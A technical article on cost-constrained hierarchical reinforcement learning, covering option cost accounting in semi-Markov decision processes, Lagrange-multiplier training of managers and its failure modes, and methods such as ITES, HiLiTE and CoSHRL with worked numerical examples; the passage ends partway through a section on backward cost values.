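# Cost constraints on policies that choose among options in semi-Markov decision processes

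## Options, semi-Markov decisions and expected-cost constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Other quantities often matter too. A delivery robot earns reward for each parcel, but it also drains its battery and occasionally bumps into things. Its owner may want to limit these costs separately rather than combine them with reward in a single score, where enough parcels could make up for any number of collisions. Researchers usually write such a limit as a constraint on expected cost.

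Many agents work on two levels. A manager picks a skill, such as going down a corridor, and a worker carries it out one movement at a time until the skill ends and the manager picks another. The manager decides far less often than the agent moves, and costs accumulate between its decisions. If the cost limit applies to the manager's choices, whether the agent's actual behaviour stays within it depends largely on how those accumulated costs are counted.

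### Limits on expected cost

The usual model of a decision problem without constraints is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the environment is in a state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, in each state. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of γ^t rₜ, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay.

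A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost cₜ ≥ 0 at every step and a limit d on its expected discounted sum:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t cₜ ] ≤ d

The reward objective and the cost constraint use the same discount factor γ. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, also uses a single discount factor because applications with two are relatively rare and very difficult to solve.

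Discounting by γ is equivalent to giving every cost its full weight in a process that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The process is still running at step t with probability γ^t, so its expected total cost equals the expected discounted cost. A later collision counts for less because the process is less likely to last until it happens. This is why Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, can treat discounted cost as a special case of total cost.

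### Options and the manager's clock

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave the two-level agent its standard form. It defines an option as a skill with three parts: a set of states where the option may start, a policy for choosing actions, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state the option reaches. One of the paper's examples is opening a door. The option may start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always lasts one step. If an option can time out, its termination condition depends on what has happened since the option began, but on nothing earlier.

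The manager is the policy that chooses the next option whenever one ends, and the worker is the policy that picks actions while an option runs. A primitive step is one action and one environment transition. A decision epoch is a moment when the manager chooses an option. If the option chosen at epoch e starts at step tₑ and lasts τₑ primitive steps, the next epoch is at step tₑ₊₁ = tₑ + τₑ.

The manager faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) rather than an MDP, because each choice lasts a variable and possibly random time. One may take three steps and the next three hundred. Sutton and colleagues prove that for any MDP and any set of options on it, choosing only among those options and running each to its end gives an SMDP. This follows because the starting state and the option together determine the expected discounted reward along the way and the joint distribution of the stopping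 state and the duration, which are enough to define an SMDP. The theorem assumes that the options are fixed, but while the workers are still learning, durations and stopping states shift, so the manager faces a slightly different SMDP after each round of training.

Adding a cost and a limit turns the manager's problem into a constrained semi-Markov decision process (CSMDP). *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) builds on this model to plan for robots that cannot observe their own state directly. The central part of the model is p(s′, τ | s, a), the probability that a choice a made in state s ends in state s′ after τ steps. The joint probability matters because an option's duration can depend on where it ends. For example, an option might end quickly at the far door when the corridor is clear, but slowly back at the near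 door when something blocks it. Averaging duration and destination separately would then give the wrong cost.

Constrained problems of this type predate options. Beutler and Ross (1986), in *Time-average optimal constrained semi-Markov decision processes*, maximised time-average reward under a limit on time-average cost, where costs had both running and switching components. A later paper, *Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards*, distinguishes the expected reward per unit of time over a long horizon from the expected total reward over the first n choices divided by their expected duration. Both averages divide by the duration of choices, whereas the discounted problem uses duration as an exponent, which is easier to get wrong.

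### Counting the cost of an option

Let C(s, o), the option cost, be the expected cost from starting option o in state s until it stops, discounted to its start. With the steps of the option numbered from 0,

C(s, o) = E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) c_(τ−1) ]

Let V_C(s) be the manager's cost value in s, the expected discounted cost from a decision epoch in s to the end of the episode. Then

V_C(s) = E[ C(s, o) + γ^τ V_C(s′) ]

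where the expectation covers the manager's choice of o, the duration τ and the stopping state s′. Sutton and colleagues derive this equation for reward. Nothing in the derivation depends on the quantity being a reward, so cost can take its place. The planning algorithm of Jamgochian and colleagues follows the equation line by line. While it simulates an option, it adds each step's cost to a running total with weight γ^τ and then raises τ by one. When the option stops, it multiplies the estimated cost of everything afterwards by γ^τ and adds that on.

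Is a limit on V_C at the start state the same limit as the one in the CMDP? It is, and unrolling the equation proves it. Write C₀, C₁, C₂, … for the option costs at successive decision epochs, with t₀ = 0. Replace V_C(s′) by its own expression, then do the same again at the next epoch. The discount factors multiply, and γ^(τ₀) × γ^(τ₁) = γ^(τ₀+τ₁) = γ^(t₂), so after n options

V_C(s₀) = E[ C₀ + γ^(t₁) C₁ + γ^(t₂) C₂ + … + γ^(tₙ) × (cost-to-go at epoch n) ]

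The cost-to-go is the expected cost from a given moment to the end of the episode. Its term vanishes as n grows. Every option lasts at least one step, so tₙ is at least n. If no single step costs more than some maximum m, the cost-to-go is at most m/(1 − γ), and the whole term is at most γ^n m/(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero. (With γ = 1 this bound fails, and the argument needs episodes of limited length instead.)

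In each remaining term, γ^(tₑ) Cₑ, step i of the option has weight γ^i inside Cₑ. Multiplying by γ^(tₑ) turns that weight into γ^(tₑ+i), the weight the same primitive step has in the CMDP, so the term equals the expected discounted cost of primitive steps tₑ to tₑ₊₁ − 1. The expectation Cₑ can replace the cost that actually occurs because, given the state and the option at epoch e, nothing earlier affects what follows. Options follow one another without gaps or overlaps, so each primitive step belongs to exactly one option, and the terms add up to E[ Σ γ^t cₜ ].

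The constraint V_C(s₀) ≤ d over options is therefore equivalent to the original constraint over primitive steps, provided that the inner sum includes the cost of every step at its proper weight and the discount factor between one option and the next is γ^τ, where τ is the option's duration in primitive steps. A manager that discounts once per choice, for example, enforces a different constraint.

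*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the accounting in its simplest form, with two levels. A high-level controller sets subgoals for a low-level one, and the constraint limits a double sum of costs, over the high-level controller's intervals and over the k primitive steps inside each. Every duration τ equals k and the sum is undiscounted, so there are no discount exponents to check, only whether the inner sum includes the cost of every primitive step.

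The equivalence holds for a given way of behaving, so a manager may still do worse than a policy that picks every action afresh. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of four rooms and eight options that each lead to a hallway. When the goal is in the middle of a room, planning with these options alone can never completely solve the task, because they take the agent only to hallways. Similarly, if every available option crosses a wet floor, no manager can meet a cost limit that a step-by-step policy might meet by walking around the wet area.

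V_C also applies only at decision epochs. While an option is running, the cost-to-go depends on both the state and the option. In an example from the same paper, picking up an object and putting it down may require different actions in the same state.

### A corridor with a wet floor

Suppose a corridor option always lasts 20 steps. A wet patch in the middle costs 1 at each of steps 8, 9 and 10, counted from 0, and γ = 0.99. The option cost is

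0.99⁸ + 0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁰ = 0.923 + 0.914 + 0.904 = 2.74

If the manager runs the option twice in a row, the second run starts 20 steps later, and 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. The recursion gives 2.74 + 0.818 × 2.74 = 4.98. Counting primitive steps directly gives the same total. The second run meets the wet patch at steps 28, 29 and 30, with weights 0.755, 0.747 and 0.740, which add 2.24 to the first run's 2.74. Without discounting, the total would be 6.

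A limit of d = 5 therefore allows two runs. A third would start at step 40 and add 0.669 × 2.74 = 1.83, for a total of 6.82. If the manager ran the corridor forever, V_C would satisfy V_C = 2.74 + 0.818 V_C, which gives about 15.05. Under the average-cost criteria of the older literature, the same behaviour would cost 3 units per 20 steps, or 0.15 per step.

### Expected cost and the cost of a single run

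The constraint applies to expected cost, so a single run may exceed the limit. Suppose the manager chooses once between the corridor, which has a reward of 10, and a detour, which has a reward of 4 and no cost. The limit is about 1.37, exactly half the corridor's option cost. A manager that always makes the same choice must take the detour and earn 4. A manager that tosses a fair coin does better, earning 7 on average while meeting the limit. However, half of its runs cost nothing and the other half cost twice the limit.

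The coin is no trick of the example. In an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state at once. Geibel points out that this fails under constraints: the best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where episodes start. (In his experiments on randomly generated problems, randomisation turned out to occur very rarely.)

Chance in the environment has the same effect as chance in the policy. Jamgochian and colleagues test their planner on a robot that moves along a line and incurs a cost of 1 for each step spent beyond position 12, under a limit of 0.1. The mean discounted cost over 100 simulations was 0.027. A single step beyond position 12 costs ten times the limit before discounting, so probably only a few of the runs went that far.

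For some costs, a limit on the expected value is unsuitable. Geibel gives the example of a battery-powered robot that should never run out of energy, or should do so only with some small probability. For such cases he considers requiring that the probability of a run's cost reaching a threshold x be at most p. By Markov's inequality, if costs are non-negative, this probability is at most the expected cost divided by x. An expected-cost limit of 5 therefore ensures that at most one run in ten costs 50 or more, but it ensures almost nothing about runs that cost slightly more than 5. Using the same inequality to ensure that at most one run in ten costs 5 or more would require a limit of 0.5, which will often be far stricter than necessary. Geibel instead tries different limits on expected cost, estimates how often runs reach the threshold, and keeps the best policy whose runs reach it rarely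 enough.

A limit that holds at every moment is stricter still. *Hard Constrained Semi-Markov Decision Processes* motivates it with a sensor network that stops working once its energy is gone. *Semi-Markov decision processes* (2007) studies a constraint on the average cost per unit of time along the path the process actually takes. One way to keep a limit on single runs is to base the policy's choices partly on the cost the run has already incurred. Geibel did this by adding the accumulated cost, divided into N intervals, to the state. With discounting, the state must also include the time, which multiplies the number of states by N × T for episodes of up to T steps. This method gave the worst results of the four he compared.

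In this literature, words such as "hard" and "safe" do not reliably show which limit an author means. Jamgochian and colleagues define hard cost constraints as limits on expected cost. In *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) train options to avoid states where the outcome is hard to predict, by penalising the variance of the agent's prediction error. Ordinary squares in their grid world give a reward of 0, and slippery ones give a random reward between −15 and 15. Both have the same mean reward, so a limit on an expected sum of these rewards could not distinguish them, but the variance penalty can.

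Methods that limit expected cost in two-level agents differ in where they apply the limit. Jamgochian and colleagues weight cost by a Lagrange multiplier and guide the manager towards options whose reward is high after the weighted cost is subtracted. A second approach enforces the limit at the top level and gives the options no budgets. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports this approach by arguing that existing methods could neither keep the thresholds of repeated worker calls within the total nor train a worker to do well under any given threshold. A third approach gives each option its own budget, as in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022), where the shared limit links planning problems that would otherwise be separate.

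## Choosing options with a Lagrange multiplier on cost

Suppose a delivery robot has twelve options and a limit of 5 on its expected collision cost. Its designer could divide the 5 among the options, but a good division depends on how often the manager will call each option, in which states, and how much reward more careful behaviour would lose. A Lagrange multiplier makes the division unnecessary. It is a single number λ, the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost, and it applies to every option. The manager picks the option that is best after this subtraction, and training adjusts λ until the total expected cost meets the limit.

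Using the same λ everywhere also avoids waste. Suppose the cost limit is divided so that one more unit of cost would earn 3 more reward in the loading bay but only 1 more in the corridor. Moving a unit from the corridor to the loading bay would then gain 2 reward without raising the total cost. A single λ prevents such differences from persisting, because the manager accepts extra cost exactly when it earns more than λ reward per unit.

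### Reward minus the price of cost

Let V_R(s₀) be the expected discounted reward from the start state, the counterpart of V_C(s₀). The Lagrangian combines the two with the limit:

L = V_R(s₀) − λ (V_C(s₀) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary semi-Markov problem. Let R(s, o) be the expected reward of an option, discounted to its start, just as C(s, o) is its expected cost. V_R and V_C add up these quantities over the same decision epochs with the same weights γ^(tₑ), so

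L = E[ Σ γ^(tₑ) ( R(sₑ, oₑ) − λ C(sₑ, oₑ) ) ] + λd

The term λd is the same for every manager and does not affect the choice. What remains is the objective of an unconstrained manager whose options have reward R(s, o) − λC(s, o). Its best value in each state satisfies

V_λ(s) = max over o of { R(s, o) − λ C(s, o) + E[ γ^τ V_λ(s′) ] }

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) make the same reduction for agents without options. They add the weighted constraint terms to each step's reward, so existing learning algorithms can maximise the Lagrangian without modification.

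Raising λ never makes the best manager more costly. Take two prices λ₁ < λ₂, and let managers 1 and 2 be the best at each, with rewards R₁, R₂ and costs C₁, C₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂ and R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)C₁ ≥ (λ₂ − λ₁)C₂, so C₂ ≤ C₁. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) proves this for average cost per step and shows that reward cannot rise with λ either. A training procedure can therefore find the right λ by dual ascent, raising λ when cost is above the limit and lowering it when cost is below.

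### The training loop

For agents without options, the standard loop keeps one value network for reward and another for cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a typical version. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same state. The policy learns from the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, and dual ascent then updates λ. With options, the loop must also keep track of duration:

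1. In state s the manager picks an option o, and the worker runs it until it stops in state s′ after τ primitive steps. Meanwhile the program adds up the reward R and the cost C of those steps, both discounted to the option's start.
2. The program stores s, o, R, C, τ and s′.
3. It moves the reward critic Q_R(s, o), an estimate of expected reward from that choice onwards, towards R + γ^τ Q_R(s′, o′), where o′ is the manager's next choice. It moves the cost critic Q_C(s, o) towards C + γ^τ Q_C(s′, o′).
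4. It changes the manager to favour options with a high Q_R(s, o) − λQ_C(s, o).
5. It estimates V_C(s₀), either from recent episodes or from the cost critic at start states, and sets λ to max(0, λ + η(V_C(s₀) − d)), where η is a step size.

A single critic for R − λC would be enough for step 4, but its targets would shift every time λ changed, and it could not supply the cost estimate in step 5.

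The loop also needs the manager to adapt to the current λ before λ changes. Paternain and colleagues analyse a version in which a learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ before each update. Because this can take too much computation, many programs update the policy and λ in parallel, with the policy learning faster. The problem is worse while the workers are still learning, because their options change and the manager may respond to the current λ using outdated costs for those options.

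### A fast option and a slow one

Suppose the manager makes one choice per episode. A fast option gives reward 10 and cost 4, a slow one gives reward 6 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is d = 1. If the manager picks the fast option with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 4p. The limit requires p ≤ 1/4, so the best manager uses p = 1/4 and has an expected reward of 7. A manager that always makes the same choice must pick the slow option to meet the limit, and its reward is 6.

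The Lagrangian gives the same answer:

L = 6 + 4p − λ(4p − 1) = 6 + λ + 4p(1 − λ)

When λ is below 1, p = 1 is best and L is 10 − 3λ. When λ is above 1, p = 0 is best and L is 6 + λ. The dual function gives this maximum value of L for each λ. For any λ ≥ 0, it is an upper bound on the reward of every manager that keeps the limit, because V_C(s₀) − d is then zero or negative and L is at least the reward. The lowest bound is 7, at λ = 1, which equals the best manager's reward. This λ is also the reward gained per unit increase in the limit. For example, raising the limit from 1 to 2 would allow p = 1/2 and increase the reward from 7 to 8.

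Strong duality holds when the lowest upper bound equals the best achievable reward, so that the duality gap is zero. Without randomisation it fails in this example, because no value of the multiplier makes a deterministic manager behave like one that is fast a quarter of the time. The dual function is unchanged, since the maximum that defines it is always attained at p = 0 or p = 1, but the best deterministic manager earns 6, which leaves a gap of 1.

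Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for constrained problems in general if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with some slack (Slater's condition). Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, so their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which records how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Reward and cost are both linear in this measure, and the measures that policies can produce form a convex set. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, and strong duality follows from a standard theorem.

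A simpler argument is enough to show that the duality gap is zero for managers. A manager can toss a coin once, before its first option, and then follow one of two fixed managers to the end of the episode. Its expected reward and cost are then the weighted averages of theirs, so the attainable pairs of cost and reward form a convex set. In the example, these pairs lie on the straight line from cost 0 and reward 6 to cost 4 and reward 10. The gap is zero only relative to the best manager using the same options.

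Constrained problems may need randomised policies, as Geibel and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) both point out, but a problem with a single constraint needs very little randomisation. Beutler and Ross showed in 1985 that some optimal policy is either deterministic or tosses a biased coin at every epoch to choose between two deterministic policies. A note added in proof shows that the coin is needed in at most one state. They extended the analysis to semi-Markov problems in 1986 and again found that randomising in one state is enough.

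The coin's bias is harder to find when the manager tosses it repeatedly, because each toss affects which states come next. According to the 1985 paper, mixing two policies half and half at every epoch does not generally give a cost halfway between theirs. The paper's proof shows only that a bias exists that meets the limit exactly. *Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards* gives linear programs that compute optimal policies for finite problems. It also shows that its two kinds of average can require different mixtures.

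*Continuous time discounted jump Markov decision processes* shows that, in these processes, strategies that change actions between jumps are equivalent to randomised strategies that change actions only at jumps, even under constraints. This equivalence does not carry over directly to options, because the environment can change state at every primitive step while an option runs.

Strong duality can also fail when the limit must hold for a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two bounds. The duality gap is positive unless the bounds are equal. Requiring the limit to hold for every way a half-trained worker might behave is a problem of this kind, and the zero-gap theorem does not cover it.

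### Why the last manager may break the limit

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from strong duality that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the optimal multipliers. In the example, though, finding λ = 1 does not ensure that the policy meets the cost limit. With this multiplier, the fast option is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the slow one is also worth 6, so every p is equally good, including p = 1, which has a cost of four times the limit.

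Dual ascent produces the right mixture, but only as an average over training rounds. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size η is 0.1, and the manager chooses the best option at each λ, breaking ties in favour of the slow option. A fast round exceeds the cost limit by 3 and raises λ by 0.3, while a slow round is 1 below the limit and lowers λ by 0.1. The manager chooses the fast option at the first four values of λ, which are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. After that, λ cycles through 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and the manager chooses the slow option three times and then the fast option once. Over each cycle, the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7. But if training stops and the latest manager is deployed, it will either always choose the fast option, with a cost of 4, or always choose the slow option, with a reward of 6.

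The average is reliable for a simple reason. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost of that round. (It raises λ by more than this only when the rule against negative values applies.) Adding up K rounds gives

average cost − d ≤ (λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK)

As long as λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks as K grows. In the example, λ never exceeds 1.2, so after 100 rounds the average cost is at most 0.12 above the limit. This bound does not apply to the cost of an individual round.

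The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues is compatible with this behaviour, since it bounds how far the dual function at the latest λ can be from the optimal reward. In the example, the dual function is 7.3 at λ = 0.9 and 7.2 at λ = 1.2. Both are close to the optimal reward of 7, although the managers at those two values of λ have costs of 4 and 0. A smaller step size would bring the dual values closer to 7 but wouldn't stop the manager from switching.

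Gradual learning may not help. If p changes in small steps, it rises while λ is below 1, and λ rises while p is above 1/4, so the pair can circle the solution instead of settling there. One remedy is to save managers during training and draw one at random at the start of each episode, which reproduces the average. Another is to deploy the best saved manager whose own measured cost is within the limit. In this example, that would be the slow one, with 1 unit less reward.

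### When no mixture meets the limit

If the slow option in the example costs 2 instead, every mixture costs at least 2, so none can meet the limit of 1. The dual function becomes the larger of 10 − 3λ and 6 − λ, which decreases without bound as λ grows, so it has no minimum. In each round of dual ascent, the cost exceeds the limit by at least 1, which raises λ by at least η. With η = 0.1, λ is at least 100 after 1,000 rounds.

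By then the manager is choosing the lowest-cost option almost regardless of reward. Small errors in the cost critic also matter more, since λ multiplies them. At λ = 100, an error of 0.05 in cost outweighs a real difference of 4 in reward. λ also stays high long after costs fall. Suppose the worker improves after round 1,000 and the slow option's cost drops to 0. Each slow round then lowers λ by only 0.1, so the fast option becomes attractive again only after about 990 more rounds. In a two-level agent this could happen early in training, when unskilled workers make every option high in cost.

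Paternain and colleagues note that an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier, and that restricting the policies an agent can represent may make a feasible problem infeasible. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges while avoiding the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best path exactly for each λ, the duality gap was effectively zero. They then forced the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike. Larger groups gave larger gaps, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. A small set of options restricts behaviour in a similar way. If every option crosses the wet floor, λ may grow without bound.

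The multiplier can be infinite even when a solution exists. Beutler and Ross note that a Lagrangian sometimes cannot handle the borderline case, in which the lowest attainable cost equals the limit. For example, suppose the manager picks a speed x between 0 and 1, with reward x and cost x², and the limit is 0, so only x = 0 is allowed. For any λ of at least 1/2, the best choice is x = 1/(2λ), which gets closer to 0 as λ rises but never reaches it. If λ keeps growing, that therefore does not prove that the limit is impossible to meet, but it is a good reason to measure the cost of the lowest-cost manager available.

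### ITES and the price of a subgoal

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, presents ITES, a recent method that uses a Lagrange multiplier in training the manager. The manager sets nearby positions as subgoals, and the worker earns reward for getting close to them. Each subgoal thus defines an option of k primitive steps, with k = 20 in the harder tasks and 10 in the easier ones. ITES builds on HRAC, an algorithm that trains the manager to choose subgoals about k steps away.

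The manager learns by minimising a loss with four terms:

loss = −Q_R + β₁ × (penalty for distant subgoals) − β₂ × (probability that the subgoal is safe) + λQ_C

The first and last terms are the option-level Lagrangian with its sign reversed. A separate network, the cost model, uses the agent's local observations to estimate the probability that a subgoal is safe. The researchers first used this network without a cost critic, and the manager tended to pick subgoals that were safe in themselves but that the worker could not reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. They then added a cost critic, Q_C, the expected discounted cost to the end of the episode, to account for costs on the way to the subgoal. Its training targets use the cost accumulated over each k-step interval.

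The β₂ term penalizes unsafe subgoals in addition to the penalty from λ. β₂ is 800 in the harder tasks and 10 in the easier ones. When β₂ is 800 and λ is 80, replacing a certainly unsafe subgoal with a certainly safe one lowers the loss as much as cutting expected cost by 10. In a pure Lagrangian, λ falls to zero if cost stays below the limit, and the manager then ignores cost. In ITES, the β₂ term still favours safe subgoals, so the manager may keep cost further below the limit than necessary and earn less reward.

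The update of λ differs from the standard one as well:

λ ← max(0, λ + Q_C(s, subgoal) − d)

The update has no step size, and it compares the cost still to come from state s with the full limit d, ignoring the cost the agent has already incurred. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has incurred 20, with another 15 to come. The total would be 35, which is over the limit, but the update compares 15 with 25 and lowers λ.

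If Q_C were at most d in every state, it would be at most d in the start state, and the original limit would hold. A single λ cannot enforce this in every state because its update averages over the states in the training data. If an episode costs 50, spread evenly over its length, the average cost-to-go is 25. With a limit of 25 and training that samples states evenly, λ would not tend to rise, although the episode costs twice the limit. The critic also discounts later costs, which lowers the estimate further, while the limit applies to an undiscounted total. Updating λ using only start states would fix the comparison for an expected-cost limit.

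The worker's loss also includes a safety term, with a fixed weight instead of a multiplier. A learned world model predicts the state that the worker's actions would lead to after a random number of steps between 1 and k − 1, and the cost model estimates the probability that this state is safe. The safety term favors actions that make this probability high, and its weight is 6 in the harder tasks and 0.001 in the easier ones. Summing predicted costs over the whole interval worked less well, which the researchers attribute to exploding gradients over 10 to 20 imagined steps and to accumulated prediction errors.

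### How ITES performed

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on three tasks that they classify as long-horizon and three easier navigation tasks. Two of the long-horizon tasks are mazes, one C-shaped and one W-shaped, where a simulated four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to a wall. Maze episodes last up to 500 steps. In the third long-horizon task, a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target and incurs a cost of 1 for each step the object spends in a hazardous area. The navigation tasks come from the Safety Gym benchmark, where a simple robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. One of them gives reward only when the robot reaches a goal.

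Most of the baselines have a single level. TD3LAG and PPOLAG add a multiplier to standard learning algorithms, FOCOPS and CUP approximate the cost constraint, and SafeDreamer combines a multiplier with planning in a learned world model. TD3L/R extends TD3LAG with a curriculum of intermediate goals. The table compares ITES with the best single-level method whose average cost stayed within the limit. Results are success rates for the first three tasks and rewards for the other three, averaged over five random seeds.

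| Task | Limit | ITES result | ITES cost | Best single-level result within the limit | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 0.88 | 15.2 | 0 (CUP, FOCOPS and SafeDreamer) | 6.8 to 19.4 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 0.35 | 183 | 0.05 (TD3L/R) | 154 |
| Pushing | 25 | 0.42 | 12.8 | 0 (SafeDreamer) | 6.7 |
| Point robot | 40 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 15.0 (FOCOPS) | 33.7 |
| Car robot | 40 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 15.2 (FOCOPS) | 31.7 |
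| Point robot, sparse reward | 40 | 8.64 | 33.5 | 7.64 (FOCOPS) | 22.9 |

In the C-shaped maze, the three methods with zero success had low costs mainly because the robot stayed in place. The single-level methods that moved more exceeded the cost limit: PPOLAG succeeded in 20% of episodes at a cost of 41, and TD3LAG in 13% at a cost of 133. Adding a multiplier to a single-level agent was therefore not enough in this maze. ITES had a much smaller advantage in Safety Gym, which suggests that subgoals helped mainly with finding a route.

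The average costs support the claim that ITES stays within the limit on average, but its cost in the C-shaped maze, 15.2 ± 17.3, casts doubt on the paper's claim that it does so consistently across seeds. If 17.3 is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded 25, because five numbers between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 cannot have a standard deviation above about 13.7. If it instead describes variation between episodes, some episodes exceeded 25, which a limit on expected cost permits.

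The most informative baseline for the option-level multiplier is HRAC-LAG, which the researchers made by adding a multiplier to HRAC's manager without the cost model or the imagined steps. The paper reports that HRAC, HRAC-LAG and ITES had similar success rates in the C-shaped maze, between 0.89 and 0.93, while ITES reduced cost violations by 42%. If the 42% refers to final cost relative to HRAC-LAG, HRAC-LAG's final cost was about 26, just above the limit. ITES was also safer than HRAC-LAG in the two Safety Gym tasks with ordinary rewards, at comparable success rates. The researchers attribute the difference to noisy cost estimates in HRAC-LAG. These results suggest that a multiplier on subgoals reduces cost violations somewhat, and that predicting danger directly provides much of the remaining reduction.

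The ablations, which remove one component at a time, partly support this. In the C-shaped maze, using safety terms only in the manager reduced cost substantially. Adding a safety term to the worker reduced cost further and made it less variable, because a worker without that term could still break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal. On the point-robot task, an agent with the imagined steps but no manager incurred more cost, since it could look only 10 steps ahead. The researchers also removed the cost critic Q_C on this task, but they report the outcome only as plotted curves, without numbers or a stated conclusion. The experiments therefore don't show how much λ contributes once the other safety terms are in place.

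ITES was also compared with Safe HIRO, an earlier method with subgoals, in a task where a car must drive fast without crossing boundaries. ITES earned a reward of 750, against 216 for Safe HIRO. Safe HIRO did better on the benchmark's safety measure, where lower is better (−480 against −229), but it learned from a cost signal that included the distance to the walls. Safe HIRO needs a differentiable cost function, so it could not train on the version with a yes-or-no cost.

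*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) also has two levels, but builds the safety mechanism into the skills. A control barrier function restricts a skill's actions so that the system stays inside a set of safe states, and the paper bases its guarantee for the whole method on the safety of each skill. This suits dangers that an agent should always avoid better than it suits a cost such as battery use, where the agent may spend a limited amount and the manager has to decide which options are worth it.

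## Enforcing the limit at the top without budgets for the options

With a multiplier, the manager is only penalized for cost and never compares the cost of an episode with the limit d. A manager that does make this comparison needs some way to control its workers' costs. Pankayaraj and Varakantham, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (2023), and Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), apply the limit only at the top. Their methods are called HiLiTE and CoSHRL respectively. Both papers reject the obvious alternative of giving workers a budget with each subgoal, such as "reach the loading bay at a cost of at most 2".

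### The case against budgets for workers

Pankayaraj and Varakantham give three reasons not to assign a budget to each option. Cost is usually a continuous number, so the manager would have infinitely many pairs of subgoal and budget to choose from. A worker with a budget may stop before reaching its subgoal, because doing so lowers its cost. There is also no obvious way to divide the limit among the options without giving some too little or others too much. Lu and colleagues add that constrained learning methods needed retraining whenever the limit changed, whereas a worker would have to handle a different budget on every call.

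The objection about infinitely many pairs is the weakest, since a designer can round budgets to a few levels. The largest version of HiLiTE's Grid task has seven subgoals, so five budget levels would give 35 pairs. A manager can also output the budget as a continuous number. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025), the upper level chooses what fraction of a budget to release, and the lower level picks maintenance work that fits within it. That setting is easier than a robot's, because the price of a repair is presumably known beforehand.

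Later work has also weakened the objection about retraining. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) use recorded data to train one policy that takes the budget as an input. The policy may choose only actions after which the lowest achievable expected cost fits within the budget. Simply subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs fails when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the rest of the episode costs at least 4 or to one where it can cost nothing. A budget of 2 is enough on average, but in the first state the agent would have 2 left and need at least 4. Brahmanage and Kumar instead reset the budget after each step to the lowest achievable expected cost from the new state, plus any slack. In this example, the new budget is 4 or 0, which averages 2. They prove that the expected cost stays within the original limit.

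Tests of the method covered 38 benchmark tasks, with three limits for each. Average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit in the three groups of tasks. A single policy can therefore work with many budgets, at least when the agent has one level and its budget covers the whole episode. How a manager should split the limit remains unanswered, and HiLiTE and CoSHRL avoid the question in different ways.

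### Past cost plus future cost

HiLiTE builds on a method for single-level agents by Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*. A cost value such as V_C looks forward, from a state to the end of the episode. A backward cost value is the expected cost the agent has incurred by the time it reaches that state. Both include the cost of the current state, so the expected cost of an episode that passes through state s is

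B(s) + V_C(s) − c(s)

where B is the backward value and c(s) the cost of being in s. The method requires this sum to be at most d in every state. When it updates the policy, it looks in each state for the action probabilities with the highest expected reward that still pass the test.

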